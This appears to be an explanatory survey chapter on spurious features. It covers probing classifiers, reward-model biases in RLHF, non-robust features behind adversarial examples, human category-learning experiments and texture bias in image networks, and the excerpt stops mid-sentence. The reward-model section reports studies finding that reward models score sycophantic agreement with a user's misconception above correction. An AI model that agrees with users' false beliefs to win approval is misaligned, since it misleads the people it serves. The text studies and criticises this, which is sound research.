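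Selectivity also does not show which feature a probe has found. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the target property. But a probe trained to identify profession using only male professors and female nurses could be highly selective and still detect gender, because gender is encoded in the activations and random labels are not. Distinguishing gender from profession requires a conflict test, such as running the probe on female professors and male nurses.

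Whether the language model itself relies on a feature is a separate matter. Elazar and colleagues tested this in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) by removing a feature from the activations and measuring how the model's word predictions changed. If a probe finds the feature along a direction w of length 1, the activations without it are

x′ = x − (w · x) w

Removing one direction may leave traces of the feature that a new probe can find along another, so researchers repeat the removal until linear probes no longer detect the feature. They found that a property that probes recover easily may matter little for the model's predictions.

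Removing the direction for one feature can also erase another feature that coincides with it. In the biographies where all the nurses are women and all the professors are men, a direction that separates women from men also separates nurses from professors, so removing it could erase information about both gender and profession. SHIFT reduces this problem because its autoencoder learns directions without using the biography labels.

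### Reward models and answer quality

Developers of chatbots use another classifier-like model to judge the quality of answers. A reward model is usually a language model with a new last layer that turns its activations into a single score. Unlike most probes, its training normally adjusts the rest of the model too. The training data are pairs of answers to the same question, with a record of which one a rater preferred. If r_A and r_B are the scores of two answers, the model predicts that a rater will prefer A with probability

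P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

For example, a 2-point lead for one answer over another corresponds to an 88% probability that a rater will choose it. Training minimises the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the raters' actual choices. Developers then train a chatbot to produce answers with high scores, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

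The labels record what raters preferred, so a classifier can use any feature that correlates with their preferences in place of quality. Marks and colleagues raise the concern that a rater's approval and genuinely desirable behaviour may predict these labels equally well, as gender and profession did in the biographies they studied.

Length was an early example, investigated by Singhal and colleagues in *A Long Way to Go* (2023). Later studies cite the paper for the finding that reward models often give higher scores to long answers, regardless of how helpful they are. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also considers paragraph breaks, bold type and exclamation marks, and proposes a correction applied while the reward model is scoring an answer.

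Some questions need a long answer, so length is not always a spurious feature. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites experiments in which two length corrections lowered overall accuracy on raters' preferences and more than doubled the failure rate on questions where raters preferred the longer answer. It mainly argues that correcting length alone can shift a chatbot's training towards other shortcuts, especially agreeing with the user and sounding confident. Scoring answers against a checklist does not remove the bias towards length either. In one such system, 90.2% of the weight was on things an answer should contain, and longer answers met more of those criteria.

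A reward model's bias towards agreement is easier to test when the right answer is known. *One Bias After Another* (2026) selected questions on which a reward model gave the correct answer the highest score, then added a user's suggestion. All five reward models showed a significant bias towards agreeing with the user, although the four newer ones did much better than the oldest. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) compared average scores for answers that agreed with a user's misconception and answers that corrected it. Agreement scored higher on a substantial share of the questions, so training on those scores would encourage a chatbot to repeat the misconception.

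*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) added a sycophantic prefix to the training data. A standard reward model trained on this data performed 11.4 points worse on familiar kinds of data, and 5.8 points worse on other kinds, than when trained on unaltered data. Performance fell much less for a model designed to separate quality from spurious features.

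*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) makes the features explicit by computing the reward from ratings on a list of named behaviours, each with its own weight. Its reward model was trained on Gemma's preferences under Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Although the constitution discourages sycophancy, the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive. Penalising sycophancy made the ratings of a text depend much less on whether the user claimed to like it. This correction works only for behaviours on the list, but restricting the reward model to the list also makes it harder for it to learn biases that depend on anything else.

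## Predictive features that people cannot see

People can notice hospital tags, backgrounds and answer length once they know where to look. Image networks also use features that people cannot see but that predict the label on new images from the same source. Researchers found these features by studying adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly to make a classifier give a wrong answer.

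### How tiny changes add up

Even a linear classifier has adversarial examples. Suppose it receives a colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels as 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, multiplies each by a weight of +0.05 or −0.05, and answers "cat" if the sum is positive. For one photograph, the sum is +2, which corresponds to an 88% probability of "cat".

An attacker lowers every number that has a positive weight by 4/255 and raises every number that has a negative weight by the same amount. Image files usually store 256 levels of brightness per colour, so each number moves by four levels, which is hard to see. Each change lowers the score by less than 0.001, but together they lower it by

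3,072 × 0.05 × 4/255 ≈ 2.4

The score falls to −0.4 and the probability of "cat" to 40%. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.04.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave this explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). It is incomplete for deep networks because it assumes that their output is linear near each input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found that the output was less linear in the direction of an attack than in random directions.

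The arithmetic also doesn't determine what the weights respond to. The weights might be accidents of one training run, which better training could remove, or they might respond to faint patterns that are more common in pictures of cats.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued for the second possibility. They define a feature f as any function that turns an input into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, its usefulness is its correlation with the label:

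usefulness = E[y · f(x)]

E stands for the average over the data. Robust usefulness is the correlation that remains when an attacker makes the worst change δ from a permitted set, such as all changes of at most ε per number:

robust usefulness = E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)]

A feature is robust if its correlation with the label stays positive even when an attacker alters the input. A useful, non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can cancel or reverse that correlation.

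For a linear feature with weights w_i, the attack lowers the correlation by ε × Σ|w_i|. For example, if ε is 4/255, a hypothetical feature with a usefulness of 0.8 and absolute weights that add up to 10 has a robust usefulness of 0.64. A second feature with the same usefulness but absolute weights that add up to 100 has a robust usefulness of −0.77, so it points to the wrong label under attack.

Ordinary training lowers the loss with any useful feature, robust or not. Adversarial training discourages non-robust ones by minimising the loss on the worst permitted version of each image:

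minimise over θ: E[max over δ of ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y)]

### Training on labels that look wrong

To find out whether non-robust features occur in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which only those features matched the labels. They used CIFAR-10 and a version of ImageNet with nine groups of animals:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original images.
2. Choose a new target class for each training image, either at random or by always moving to the next class in the list.
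3. Alter the image slightly until the network assigns it to the target class.
4. Save the altered image with the target class as its label.
5. Train a new network on these images, and test it on unaltered photographs with their true labels.

For CIFAR-10, the limit on the alterations equals about two brightness levels per number if the change is spread evenly. To a person, the new training set looks like the old one with wrong labels. In the version with shifted labels, every picture labelled "cat" shows a bird. The new networks nevertheless recognised many ordinary photographs correctly (accuracy in per cent):

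| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, nine groups |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered images, random labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered images, shifted labels | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Because the labels were shifted, a network that had learned the visible features would label a bird as a cat and get every ordinary photograph wrong. On CIFAR-10, where guessing would be right 10% of the time, the network gave the true label for 43.7% of the photographs and the shifted label for 16.2%.

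As a control, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with photographs altered to make an adversarially trained network, which relies less on non-robust features, misclassify them. The new network gave the true label for only 5.8% of the photographs and the shifted label for 65.5%. The alterations made using the ordinary network therefore carried information about the true classes that the control alterations mostly lacked.

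Non-robust features may also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often works on another. If both networks learned the same faint patterns, changing those patterns affects both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the data with shifted labels. The architectures that did better on ordinary photographs were also more vulnerable to attacks designed for the original network.

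### A dataset restricted to robust features

In a companion experiment, they tried to remove the non-robust features from the training images. For each CIFAR-10 image, they took another image at random and altered it until an adversarially trained network had nearly the same last-layer activations for both. They gave the altered image the first image's label. It should then contain the features that the adversarially trained network uses, while any other features left from the random image no longer predict the label. They made a "non-robust dataset" in the same way from an ordinary network's activations.

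The table gives accuracy on the original test images, without an attack and under attacks of two strengths:

| Training | No attack | Weaker attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8 | 82.5 | 70.9 |
| Ordinary, robust dataset | 85.4 | 48.2 | 21.9 |
| Ordinary, non-robust dataset | 87.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Ordinary training produced a much more robust network when only the images were changed, so the vulnerability comes partly from the data. But that network was still far less robust than an adversarially trained one.

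*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reports a wider gap. Under an attack that changed each number by up to 8/255, accuracy was 61.6% after adversarial training and 2.0% after ordinary training on a robust dataset. The paper's measurements suggest that the network trained on the robust dataset had again learned non-robust features. Like the training sets in earlier sections, the robust dataset evidently fits more than one category definition.

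### Why the objection is a human one

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are "a fundamentally *human* phenomenon". A simple case shows what they mean. Suppose one measurement averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. Another averages +0.05 and −0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Each alone gives the right label 84% of the time. If the two are independent, the best linear classifier weights each by its average divided by its variance:

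first: 1 / 1² = 1

second: 0.05 / 0.05² = 20

Changing the second measurement by 0.1 shifts the score by 2, as much as changing the first by 2 does. Multiplying the second by 20 would make the two statistically identical, so the data give no reason to call it the worse feature. It is non-robust only because people count a change of 0.1 as small. Ilyas and colleagues prove a general version of this for normally distributed data, where adversarial training makes the classifier less sensitive to such measurements even though they are useful.

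"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" argues that an explanation of a network that relies on non-robust features cannot be both faithful to the network and meaningful to people. A feature-attribution heatmap that looks like noise may therefore be accurate.

### The Distill discussion

*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) presented six comments on the paper in the online journal Distill. One of them, *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), concerned the random labels. Suppose a visible feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker can change it by 0.1. Random relabelling removes the feature's correlation with the label, but pushing images towards their new labels restores a little of it, so images labelled "cat" average +0.1 and those labelled "dog" average −0.1. A network could learn the visible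 feature from this small difference. Goh attributed at least 23.5 of 88 percentage points of accuracy to such leakage.

The shifted labels are designed to prevent this, as the original group replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019). If every cat has the label "dog", the attack lowers the visible feature only from 1 to 0.9, and that feature still points to the wrong class. The 43.7% result is therefore better evidence than the 63.3% result.

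Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples without such predictive features. He altered CIFAR-10 images to fool one network while ten others, trained from different starting weights, still gave the true label. When each pixel value could change by at most 8/255, these images fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. Ordinary adversarial examples fooled the new network 52.1% of the time.

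He then repeated the training experiment with shifted labels. A network trained on his images gave the true label for 2.5% of ordinary photographs and the shifted label for 75.9%, so it had learned the visible features. For a network trained on ordinary adversarial examples, the figures were 23.7% and 40.4%. Non-robust features still contributed to that network's predictions, but visible features had more influence, unlike in Ilyas and colleagues' experiment. Which kind of feature has more influence seems to depend on how the attack works.

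Nakkiran also produced adversarial examples from data without any natural non-robust features. The images were all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% were mislabelled. A simple rule based on brightness would withstand very large changes to the images. But once a ResNet18 had memorised the wrong labels, tiny alterations changed its classification of almost every test image. It was robust after one pass through the data, before it had memorised the wrong labels.

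Engstrom and colleagues accepted these results and replied that they had never meant to attribute all adversarial examples to useful features. They had claimed that removing the accidental flaws of training would not eliminate adversarial examples, because the useful non-robust features would remain. This reply is sound, although the paper's title suggests the stronger claim. They added that Nakkiran's images fit their account of transfer, since new networks are not fooled by the images and learn nothing useful from them.

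The definitions are easier to criticise than the experiments. Nakkiran calls them vacuous because any robust feature can be made into a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the data, for example by adding a term that is zero on natural images but changes sharply next to them. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition includes features that combine a robust, useful part with a non-robust, useless one. But if the attacks had relied only on such features, they would have flipped only the useless part, and a network trained on the shifted labels would not have recognised ordinary photographs, as it did.

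### Whether other training methods use these features

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) proposed a stricter standard in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, under which a real feature should be useful across different training methods. They tried three methods that learn from unlabeled images: matching altered copies of the same picture, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. After training with each method, they fitted a linear probe to the activations and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained with natural images.

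On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the three methods and ordinary labelled training was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between training methods, even between models with the same architecture. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a training method.

This result does not contradict the relabelling experiment, which tested whether the features predict labels on new photographs. Training without labels does little to make a method encode a faint pattern that barely affects how a picture looks. The result may therefore show that the patterns are harder for these methods to learn, not that they are absent from the data.

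Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how common each kind of adversarial example is. They attacked one CIFAR-10 network and measured how far the average output of four other networks moved, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the typical difference between natural images of the two classes. With changes of up to one brightness level, 64.3% of successful attacks scored below 0.1 and so mainly exploited a weakness of the attacked network. With changes of up to eight levels, only 0.2% scored that low. This measure relies on the assumption that whatever several networks share comes from the data, but networks of the same design might also share a flaw.

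A competing account attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Activating one feature then partly activates others. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports that attacks exploit this interference, which was about twice as strong in non-robust models as in robust ones. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects the two accounts by reporting that adversarial training led its models to drop non-robust features, which left less overlap. Both accounts would therefore predict less interference in robust models.

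### When the features help and when they mislead

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the relabelling experiment on five small-format medical datasets. Networks trained on the altered images correctly classified 59.2% of unaltered tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.6% of unaltered chest X-rays as showing pneumonia or not, where guessing gives 50%. Mouton and colleagues chose the new labels at random, so Goh's leakage may account for part of this accuracy.

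They also found that ordinary training scored 88.6% on new tissue slides from the same source, and adversarial training 76.1%. When they degraded the test images with blur, noise, compression and similar changes, ordinary training fell to 24.9% and adversarial training to 45.8%. The pattern was similar on most of the other datasets, but not on the pneumonia one. These were artificial changes to images of 32 × 32 pixels, so the size of the effect between real hospitals is unknown.

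Non-robust features may also mislead networks on unaltered images. *Natural Jammers* (October 2026) identifies ordinary test images on which adversarially trained networks do better than standard ones, and attributes the standard networks' errors to non-robust features. Any two classifiers that make different mistakes will each do better on some images, so the attribution depends on the paper's further evidence about the cause.

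People labelled such photographs by looking at them, so they cannot have meant an invisible pattern by "cat". The pattern may still come from cats, perhaps from fine detail in their fur. In the Distill discussion, Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer showed that networks can learn to classify images from the finest detail alone. As with chest drains, whether such a feature is acceptable depends on how the classifier is used, but good results on new images do not make it the feature people meant. People also could not have discovered the difference by collecting unusual photographs, like the cow on the beach, because they cannot see which photographs contain the pattern. Ilyas and colleagues therefore needed a trained network to construct their conflict test.

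## How people select attributes when they learn a category

People who learn a category from examples also have to choose which attribute, or cue, defines it. Psychologists have studied this choice in laboratory experiments for decades. In *A Study of Thinking* (1956), Jerome Bruner, Jacqueline Goodnow and George Austin used 81 cards that varied in four attributes with three values each: the shape of the figures on the card, their colour, their number, and the number of borders. The experimenter chose a rule, such as "red circles", and showed the participant one card that fitted it. The participant then picked other cards one at a time and learned after each choice whether the card fitted.

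A rule of this kind either requires one of three values for an attribute or ignores the attribute, so there are 4⁴ − 1 = 255 possible rules, more than most people could keep track of. Some participants avoided having to do so by using a strategy that Bruner and his colleagues called conservative focusing. They kept the first card as a reference and changed one attribute at a time. Suppose the reference card shows two red circles with one border. If a card showing two green circles with one border does not fit the category, colour matters; otherwise it doesn't. Four such choices are always enough. Other participants used scanning strategies, in which they kept particular rules in mind and checked them against the cards, which puts a heavier load on memory.

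Focusing works less well with disjunctive rules, such as "red or a circle". A red circle still fits this rule if only its colour or only its shape changes, so both attributes wrongly seem irrelevant. In *Selection Strategies in Cooperative Group Concept Attainment*, McGlynn found that groups used focusing less for disjunctive rules than for conjunctive ones, which require several values at once.

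### Six ways to divide eight objects

Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins (1961) compared how hard different rules are to learn. Their participants saw eight objects one at a time, assigned each to one of two groups, and then found out whether they were right. The objects varied in three attributes with two values each. For example, they could be black or white (B/W), triangles or circles (T/C), and large or small (L/S), so BTL would be a large black triangle.

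There are 70 ways to divide eight objects into two groups of four. As *A boundedly rational model for category learning* explains, only six are structurally distinct, because the others just exchange one attribute or value for another. The table gives an example of each type and the number of divisions that belong to it:

| Type | Group A | A rule for group A | Divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | BTL, BTS, BCL, BCS | Black | 6 |
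| II | BTL, BTS, WCL, WCS | Black triangles and white circles | 6 |
| III | BTL, BCL, BTS, WTS | If large, black; if small, a triangle | 24 |
| IV | BTL, BTS, BCL, WTL | At least two of: black, triangle, large | 8 |
| V | BTL, BTS, BCL, WCS | Black, but the small circles swap groups | 24 |
| VI | BTL, BCS, WTS, WCL | One or all three of: black, triangle, large | 2 |

Type I was the easiest, followed by Type II. Types III, IV and V were harder and about equal, and Type VI was the hardest. In Type VI, changing any one attribute moves an object to the other group, so the labels are about as easy to memorise as to derive from a rule. *Evaluating Amazon's Mechanical Turk as a Tool for Experimental Behavioral Research* points out that people could memorise all eight labels in any of the problems. If they had done only that, the six types should have been about equally hard.

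Type II's position is the more surprising result. No single attribute predicts the label in Type II, whereas each attribute alone predicts it correctly for six of the eight objects in Type IV. Members of a Type IV group also resemble each other more. *REFRESH*, which presents a model of similarity and categorisation, notes that Type II should therefore be harder than Types III to V if people relied on resemblance alone. The usual explanation is selective attention, since people can ignore size in Type II. But Kenneth Kurtz and colleagues reported in 2013 that Type II's advantage depended partly on instructions that encouraged people to look for rules.

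Jacob Feldman (2000) proposed that the length of the shortest logical formula for a category would explain the whole order. He measured length by counting the attribute values in the formula, so "black" has a length of 1 and "black and triangle, or white and circle" has a length of 4. By his count, Types III, IV and V each needed 6 and Type VI needed 10. He then tested a much larger set of categories, and people learned those with longer formulas less well.

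Ronaldo Vigo objected in 2006 that some of these formulas were not the shortest. The rule for Type III in the table can be written as "large and black, or small and triangle", which mentions only four values. By that count, Types II and III should be equally hard, but people usually find Type III harder. The lengths also depend on which logical operations count as basic. If "one or the other but not both" is a basic operation, Type II needs only two values and Type VI only three, fewer than Type III. Feldman's account therefore needs more than a count of symbols. It also needs a theory of which operations come naturally to people.

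### Redundant attributes

In Shepard's problems, the labels determine which attributes a person has to use, but a person can solve a redundant-cue problem with either of two attributes, because both always agree with the label. Tom Trabasso and Gordon Bower made such problems central to their 1968 book on attention in learning. In one experiment with geometric figures, they trained people to ten correct answers in a row, after which only 17% had learned both attributes. With 50 further trials, 46% had. These numbers come from Clement (1972), *Evidence for serial learning of multiple cues in concept identification*, a master's thesis that challenged Trabasso and Bower's explanation.

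A second relevant attribute makes a problem easier. Trabasso found in his earlier thesis that people solved problems faster when colour was added as a cue redundant with the angle of part of a drawn flower. This fits the idea that people try attributes more or less at random, since two relevant attributes give them two chances of finding a solution.

Trabasso and Bower's model works as follows. After an error, the learner draws a sample of s attributes, with replacement, and notes which label goes with each value. On later trials, the learner drops any attribute that turns out to point to the wrong label. If a₁ and a₂ are the probabilities of drawing each relevant attribute, the expected proportions of people who end up with only the first, only the second, or both are

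P₁ = a₁(1 − a₂)^(s−1) / (a₁ + a₂)

P₂ = a₂(1 − a₁)^(s−1) / (a₁ + a₂)

P₁₂ = 1 − P₁ − P₂

With a₁ = a₂ = 0.2 and samples of three, 32% of people learn only the first attribute, 32% only the second and 36% both. With samples of one, nobody learns both. Norton points out in *The influence of instructions on relationships between abilities and performance* that chance determines which of these outcomes a particular person reaches.

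The gain from extra training did not fit this model, because in it learners draw a new sample only after an error, and people who have solved the problem no longer make errors. Trabasso and Bower therefore allowed the model's learners to replace a rejected attribute with a new one even after a correct answer. This accounts for the gain but adds two adjustable parameters.

Clement asked when people learn the second attribute. He showed 92 students slides that varied in colour, shape, the direction of some lines and the position of a dot. Two of these attributes predicted the label and two were irrelevant. Half the students continued until they had given 15 correct answers in a row. The others pressed a button when they thought they had the solution, stated it, and then continued until they had also given 15 correct answers in a row.

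| Group of 46 students | Named one attribute | Named both |
|---|---|---|
| Not interrupted, at the end | 28 | 18 |
| Interrupted, on stating a solution | 41 | 5 |
| Interrupted, at the end | 27 | 19 |

Of the 19 interrupted students who ended up with both attributes, 14 had named only one when they first stated a solution. Clement concluded that people mostly learn redundant attributes one after the other. The interruption did not seem to prompt the students to look for a second attribute, since the uninterrupted group ended with almost the same numbers.

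Two of Clement's results complicate this conclusion. In the interrupted group, students who learned both attributes made fewer errors while learning than those who learned one. Clement attributed this to chance, but admitted that it would cast doubt on his method if it recurred. He also showed the students slides with a single attribute, such as a circle alone. Six students who had named only one attribute in writing could classify these slides by either attribute. People may therefore learn a second attribute without mentioning it, and some may already have learned it when they stated their first solution.

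### One hypothesis or several

Clement's experiment was part of a dispute about how people search for a rule. Before their 1968 model, Bower and Trabasso had proposed the simplest theory, in which a person holds one hypothesis at a time. The person's answers are right only by chance until they adopt the correct hypothesis, and always right after that. *Component learning* extended this theory to a task with four categories, which it treated as two separate problems with one relevant attribute each. It successfully predicted how people would do on this task from the learning rates of others who had solved only one of the two problems.

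Marvin Levine developed a way to observe directly which hypothesis a person was using. After each trial with feedback, he gave four trials without feedback. Four two-valued attributes allow eight simple hypotheses, such as "A if red", and he chose the four objects so that each hypothesis led to a different series of answers.

According to Clement, Levine held that people use one hypothesis as a working hypothesis while keeping track of several others. Levine estimated that the set shrank from eight hypotheses to about three after the third trial with feedback. Three informative trials could have narrowed it to one, so people evidently retained only some of the earlier information.

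Response times seemed to support Levine's view that people were still eliminating hypotheses for a few trials after their last error. People kept getting faster during those trials, and stopped getting faster around the time they rang a bell to signal that they had the solution. Clement replied that people with a single hypothesis would also speed up as they became more confident in it. Response times alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

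### Blocking and overshadowing

Research on animal conditioning suggested another reason people might learn only one of two redundant cues. In the 1960s, Leon Kamin taught rats that a light predicted an electric shock. He then paired the light with a tone, again followed by a shock. When he tested the tone alone, these rats had learned less about it than rats that had skipped the first stage. Psychologists call this blocking. In overshadowing, the two cues appear together from the start, and animals learn less about one or both than they would if each cue appeared alone.

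Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner (1972) explained both effects by prediction error. If V_i is the strength of the association between cue i and the outcome, each trial changes it by

ΔV_i = η_i (r − ΣV)

where r is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if not, ΣV is the summed strength of all cues present, and η_i is a learning rate that is higher for more noticeable cues. After the first stage of Kamin's experiment, the light has a strength of about 1. The error is then close to 0, and the tone gains almost nothing. If light and tone start together with learning rates of 0.3 and 0.1, they share the total and end at 0.75 and 0.25. Either one alone would have reached 1.

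Nicholas Mackintosh proposed instead that animals learn to ignore the redundant cue. According to *Selectivity in associative learning*, in his theory animals pay more attention to cues that have predicted the outcome better than the other cues present. In a rival theory by John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall, animals pay more attention to cues that came before surprising outcomes. Both theories can explain blocking. If the blocked cue later becomes useful, animals should learn about it as easily as before if they had merely failed to learn about it, as in the prediction-error account, but more slowly if they had learned to ignore it. People also learn more slowly about a previously blocked cue, so the review *Attention in Learning* treats blocking as learned inattention.

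But blocking doesn't always occur. *Equidistant Landmarks Fail to Produce the Blocking Effect in Spatial Learning* describes a dispute that began when Maes and colleagues failed to find blocking in 15 experiments. Fabian Soto replied that many of the experiments had used cues of the same kind, such as two visual cues, and that several current theories predict little or no blocking with such cues.

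In human category learning, the results depend on the task. *Missing the Forest for the Trees* reports an experiment in which college students first learned to tell apart individual objects of the same category in photographs. When they then sorted the photographs into categories, they did well from the start, so they had few errors to learn from. They later did worse than a control group on new photographs, as the prediction-error account implies.

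In 2007, Lewis Bott and colleagues found no blocking when they taught people one feature that perfectly separated two types of vehicle and then showed them vehicles with many other informative features. Chen, Mo and Bott followed this up with 48 students in *How people learn features in the absence of classification error*. In 14 initial trials, the students learned a defining feature, such as whether a vehicle has airbags. They then classified vehicles described by lists of eight features, seven of which usually indicated the right type but were not needed.

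When the students later saw single features, they classified the unnecessary ones correctly 63% to 67% of the time. Corrected for guessing, this suggests they had learned about two of the seven. Students did just as well when the feedback showed only the vehicle's type, without its features. Chen and colleagues conclude from this and two further experiments that people learn which features occur together, and so link an unnecessary feature to the type through the defining feature. Such learning needs no classification errors. Hoffman and Murphy (2006), in *Category dimensionality and feature knowledge*, had already found that people could learn categories with eight informative attributes as easily as categories with four, and that they learned more features when there were eight.

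Whether people are trying to learn also affects whether blocking and overshadowing occur. In two large online studies, Schmidt and De Houwer (2019) asked participants to respond to colours while words and shapes that correlated with the colours also appeared. Participants learned these correlations without any sign of blocking or overshadowing, but both effects appeared when the instructions called for learning the correlations. Schmidt and De Houwer suggest that people learn about the redundant cue in either case but disregard it when they deliberately decide on an answer. If so, a test that asks for deliberate answers may underestimate how many attributes a person has learned.

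Earlier experience also affects overshadowing. Alcala, Prados and Urcelay (2023), in *Category relevance attenuates overshadowing in human predictive learning*, used colours and symbols as cues. When one kind had been relevant in an earlier task, cues of that kind were less prone to overshadowing. According to *Cue competition and feature representation in a category learning task* (2023), some other studies of category learning found that a conspicuous feature reduced learning about the other features, while others found that it increased it.

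### Learning where to attend

John Kruschke's ALCOVE (1992) is a mathematical model in which people gradually learn how much attention to give each attribute. It assumes that they remember examples and classify a new object by its similarity to them. The similarity of object x to a remembered example h_j is

s_j = exp(−c Σ_i α_i |h_ji − x_i|)

where α_i is the attention to attribute i and c sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. In a simplified version with two categories, coded +1 and −1, the output is o = Σ w_j s_j, where w_j links example j to a category. If t is the right answer, the attention weights change by

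Δα_i = −η (t − o) Σ_j w_j s_j c |h_ji − x_i|

Take four objects that are red or blue and large or small, with red ones in category +1. Let both attention weights be 0.5, c be 2, and the links be +0.5 for red examples and −0.5 for blue ones. When a large red object appears, its similarity is 1 to itself, 0.37 to the small red and the large blue example, and 0.14 to the small blue one. The output is

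0.5 × (1 + 0.37 − 0.37 − 0.14) ≈ 0.43

so the error is 0.57. With a learning rate η of 0.1, attention to colour rises from 0.5 to about 0.529, and attention to size falls to about 0.487. Attending to colour makes the blue examples less similar to the red object, which lowers the error. Attending to size would make the helpful small red example less similar. Over many trials, colour comes to dominate.

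If colour and shape are redundant, with every red object a triangle and every blue one a circle, they differ between exactly the same pairs of objects. Under the formula, their attention weights then change by the same amount on every trial, so if they start equal, they stay equal.

Matsuka and Corter (2008), in *Observed attention allocation processes in category learning*, had 26 people diagnose invented patients. Each patient had four symptoms, two of which perfectly predicted the disease. The symptoms stayed hidden until the participant clicked on them, so the computer could record how long each person looked at each one. Most people soon looked mainly at one of the two predictive symptoms, whereas ALCOVE and two related models had predicted equal attention to both. The group reached just over 90% accuracy after 72 of the 96 trials.

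This unequal attention fits the theory that people test simple rules and stop when one works. But the theory doesn't explain why several participants later switched from one predictive symptom to the other when their first rule already worked. Matsuka and Corter think people also weigh the effort of looking against the benefit. Clicking to see a symptom takes more effort than glancing at it, so this task may have made people more selective.

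Eye-tracking avoids that problem. Bob Rehder and Aaron Hoffman (2005) repeated Shepard's experiment while recording where people looked. According to Matsuka and Corter's summary, most people looked at all three attributes early on and later only at those they needed. They tended to narrow their gaze shortly after they had stopped making errors. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that errors gradually shift attention, because attention should then shift while people are still making errors. In a second study with a more complicated pair of categories, most people did not distribute their attention in the way that would be optimal under models based on remembered examples or typical members.

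Other eye-tracking results support learned attention. Kruschke and two colleagues (2005) found that people's eye movements during a word-association task matched the degree of blocking they showed. According to Kruschke and Hullinger (2010), people shift attention away from cues that cause errors and learn that shift as a response to those cues. Hypothesis testing and learned attention may both contribute, since people can search for a rule deliberately while past experience influences which attributes they try first.

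### Children's preference for shape

When an adult names a new object, a young child must work out which of its features define the category. A child who hears "cup" for a small blue plastic cup could take the word to refer to things of that shape, size, colour or material. Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones (1988) showed two- and three-year-olds and adults an unfamiliar object, called it a "dax", and asked which other objects were also daxes. Participants mostly extended the name to objects of the same shape, even when size or material differed. This preference, called the shape bias, was stronger in older participants and weaker when children were asked to match objects without hearing a name.

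One explanation for the shape bias is that children may learn it from their early nouns, many of which, such as "ball" and "spoon", each refer to objects of similar shape. Children could then attend to shape when they hear a new name. Smith and colleagues tested this in 2002 by teaching toddlers such a pattern before they would normally have shown the bias. Over seven weeks, 17-month-old children played with objects that had four invented names. Objects with the same name had the same shape but differed in other attributes, such as colour and material.

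The trained children extended new names to unfamiliar objects by shape, while untrained children of the same age did not. The trained children also learned object names faster outside the laboratory. The groups were small, but the experiment is good evidence that experience with names can produce a bias toward shape, because the experimenters controlled that experience.

Paul Bloom and Gil Diesendruck argue instead that children understand that names refer to kinds of thing, and attend to shape because it is usually a good indication of an object's kind. In 2003 they reported that children also chose by shape when the experimenter asked for an object "of the same kind" without naming it. A learned link between names and shape does not by itself predict this result.

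Amy Booth and Sandra Waxman (2002) found that what three-year-olds are told about an object affects which features they use to extend its name. The children saw the same simple objects with different descriptions. If the description suggested an artefact, they extended the name by shape. If it suggested an animal, for instance by mentioning its parents, they considered texture as well.

Supporters of learned attention reply that words in the descriptions, such as "mommy" and "happy," could direct children's attention to texture without any reasoning about kinds. Children have often heard these words in connection with animals, whose names depend on texture as well as shape. The training experiment is consistent with both accounts, since the toddlers may have learned to look at shape when they heard a name, or they may have learned that things with the same shape are usually of the same kind.

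## Shape or texture in ImageNet classifiers

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) reported that convolutional neural networks (CNNs) trained on ImageNet rely more on texture than on shape. When shown a cat with the skin of an elephant, people classified it as a cat, but the networks classified it as an elephant. Many researchers had thought that image networks, like children, favour shape. They thought that the early layers of a CNN detect edges, later layers combine the edges into parts such as wheels, and the last layers recognise whole objects. The paper's experiment became the standard test of which feature a network relies on, and researchers now dispute both the test and the paper's claim.

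### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos and colleagues first tried silhouettes and line drawings, which have little or no texture. People recognised them much better than networks did. But networks often fail on any picture that looks very different from their training photographs, so this result did not settle the matter. They therefore built a conflict test from images that looked more natural:

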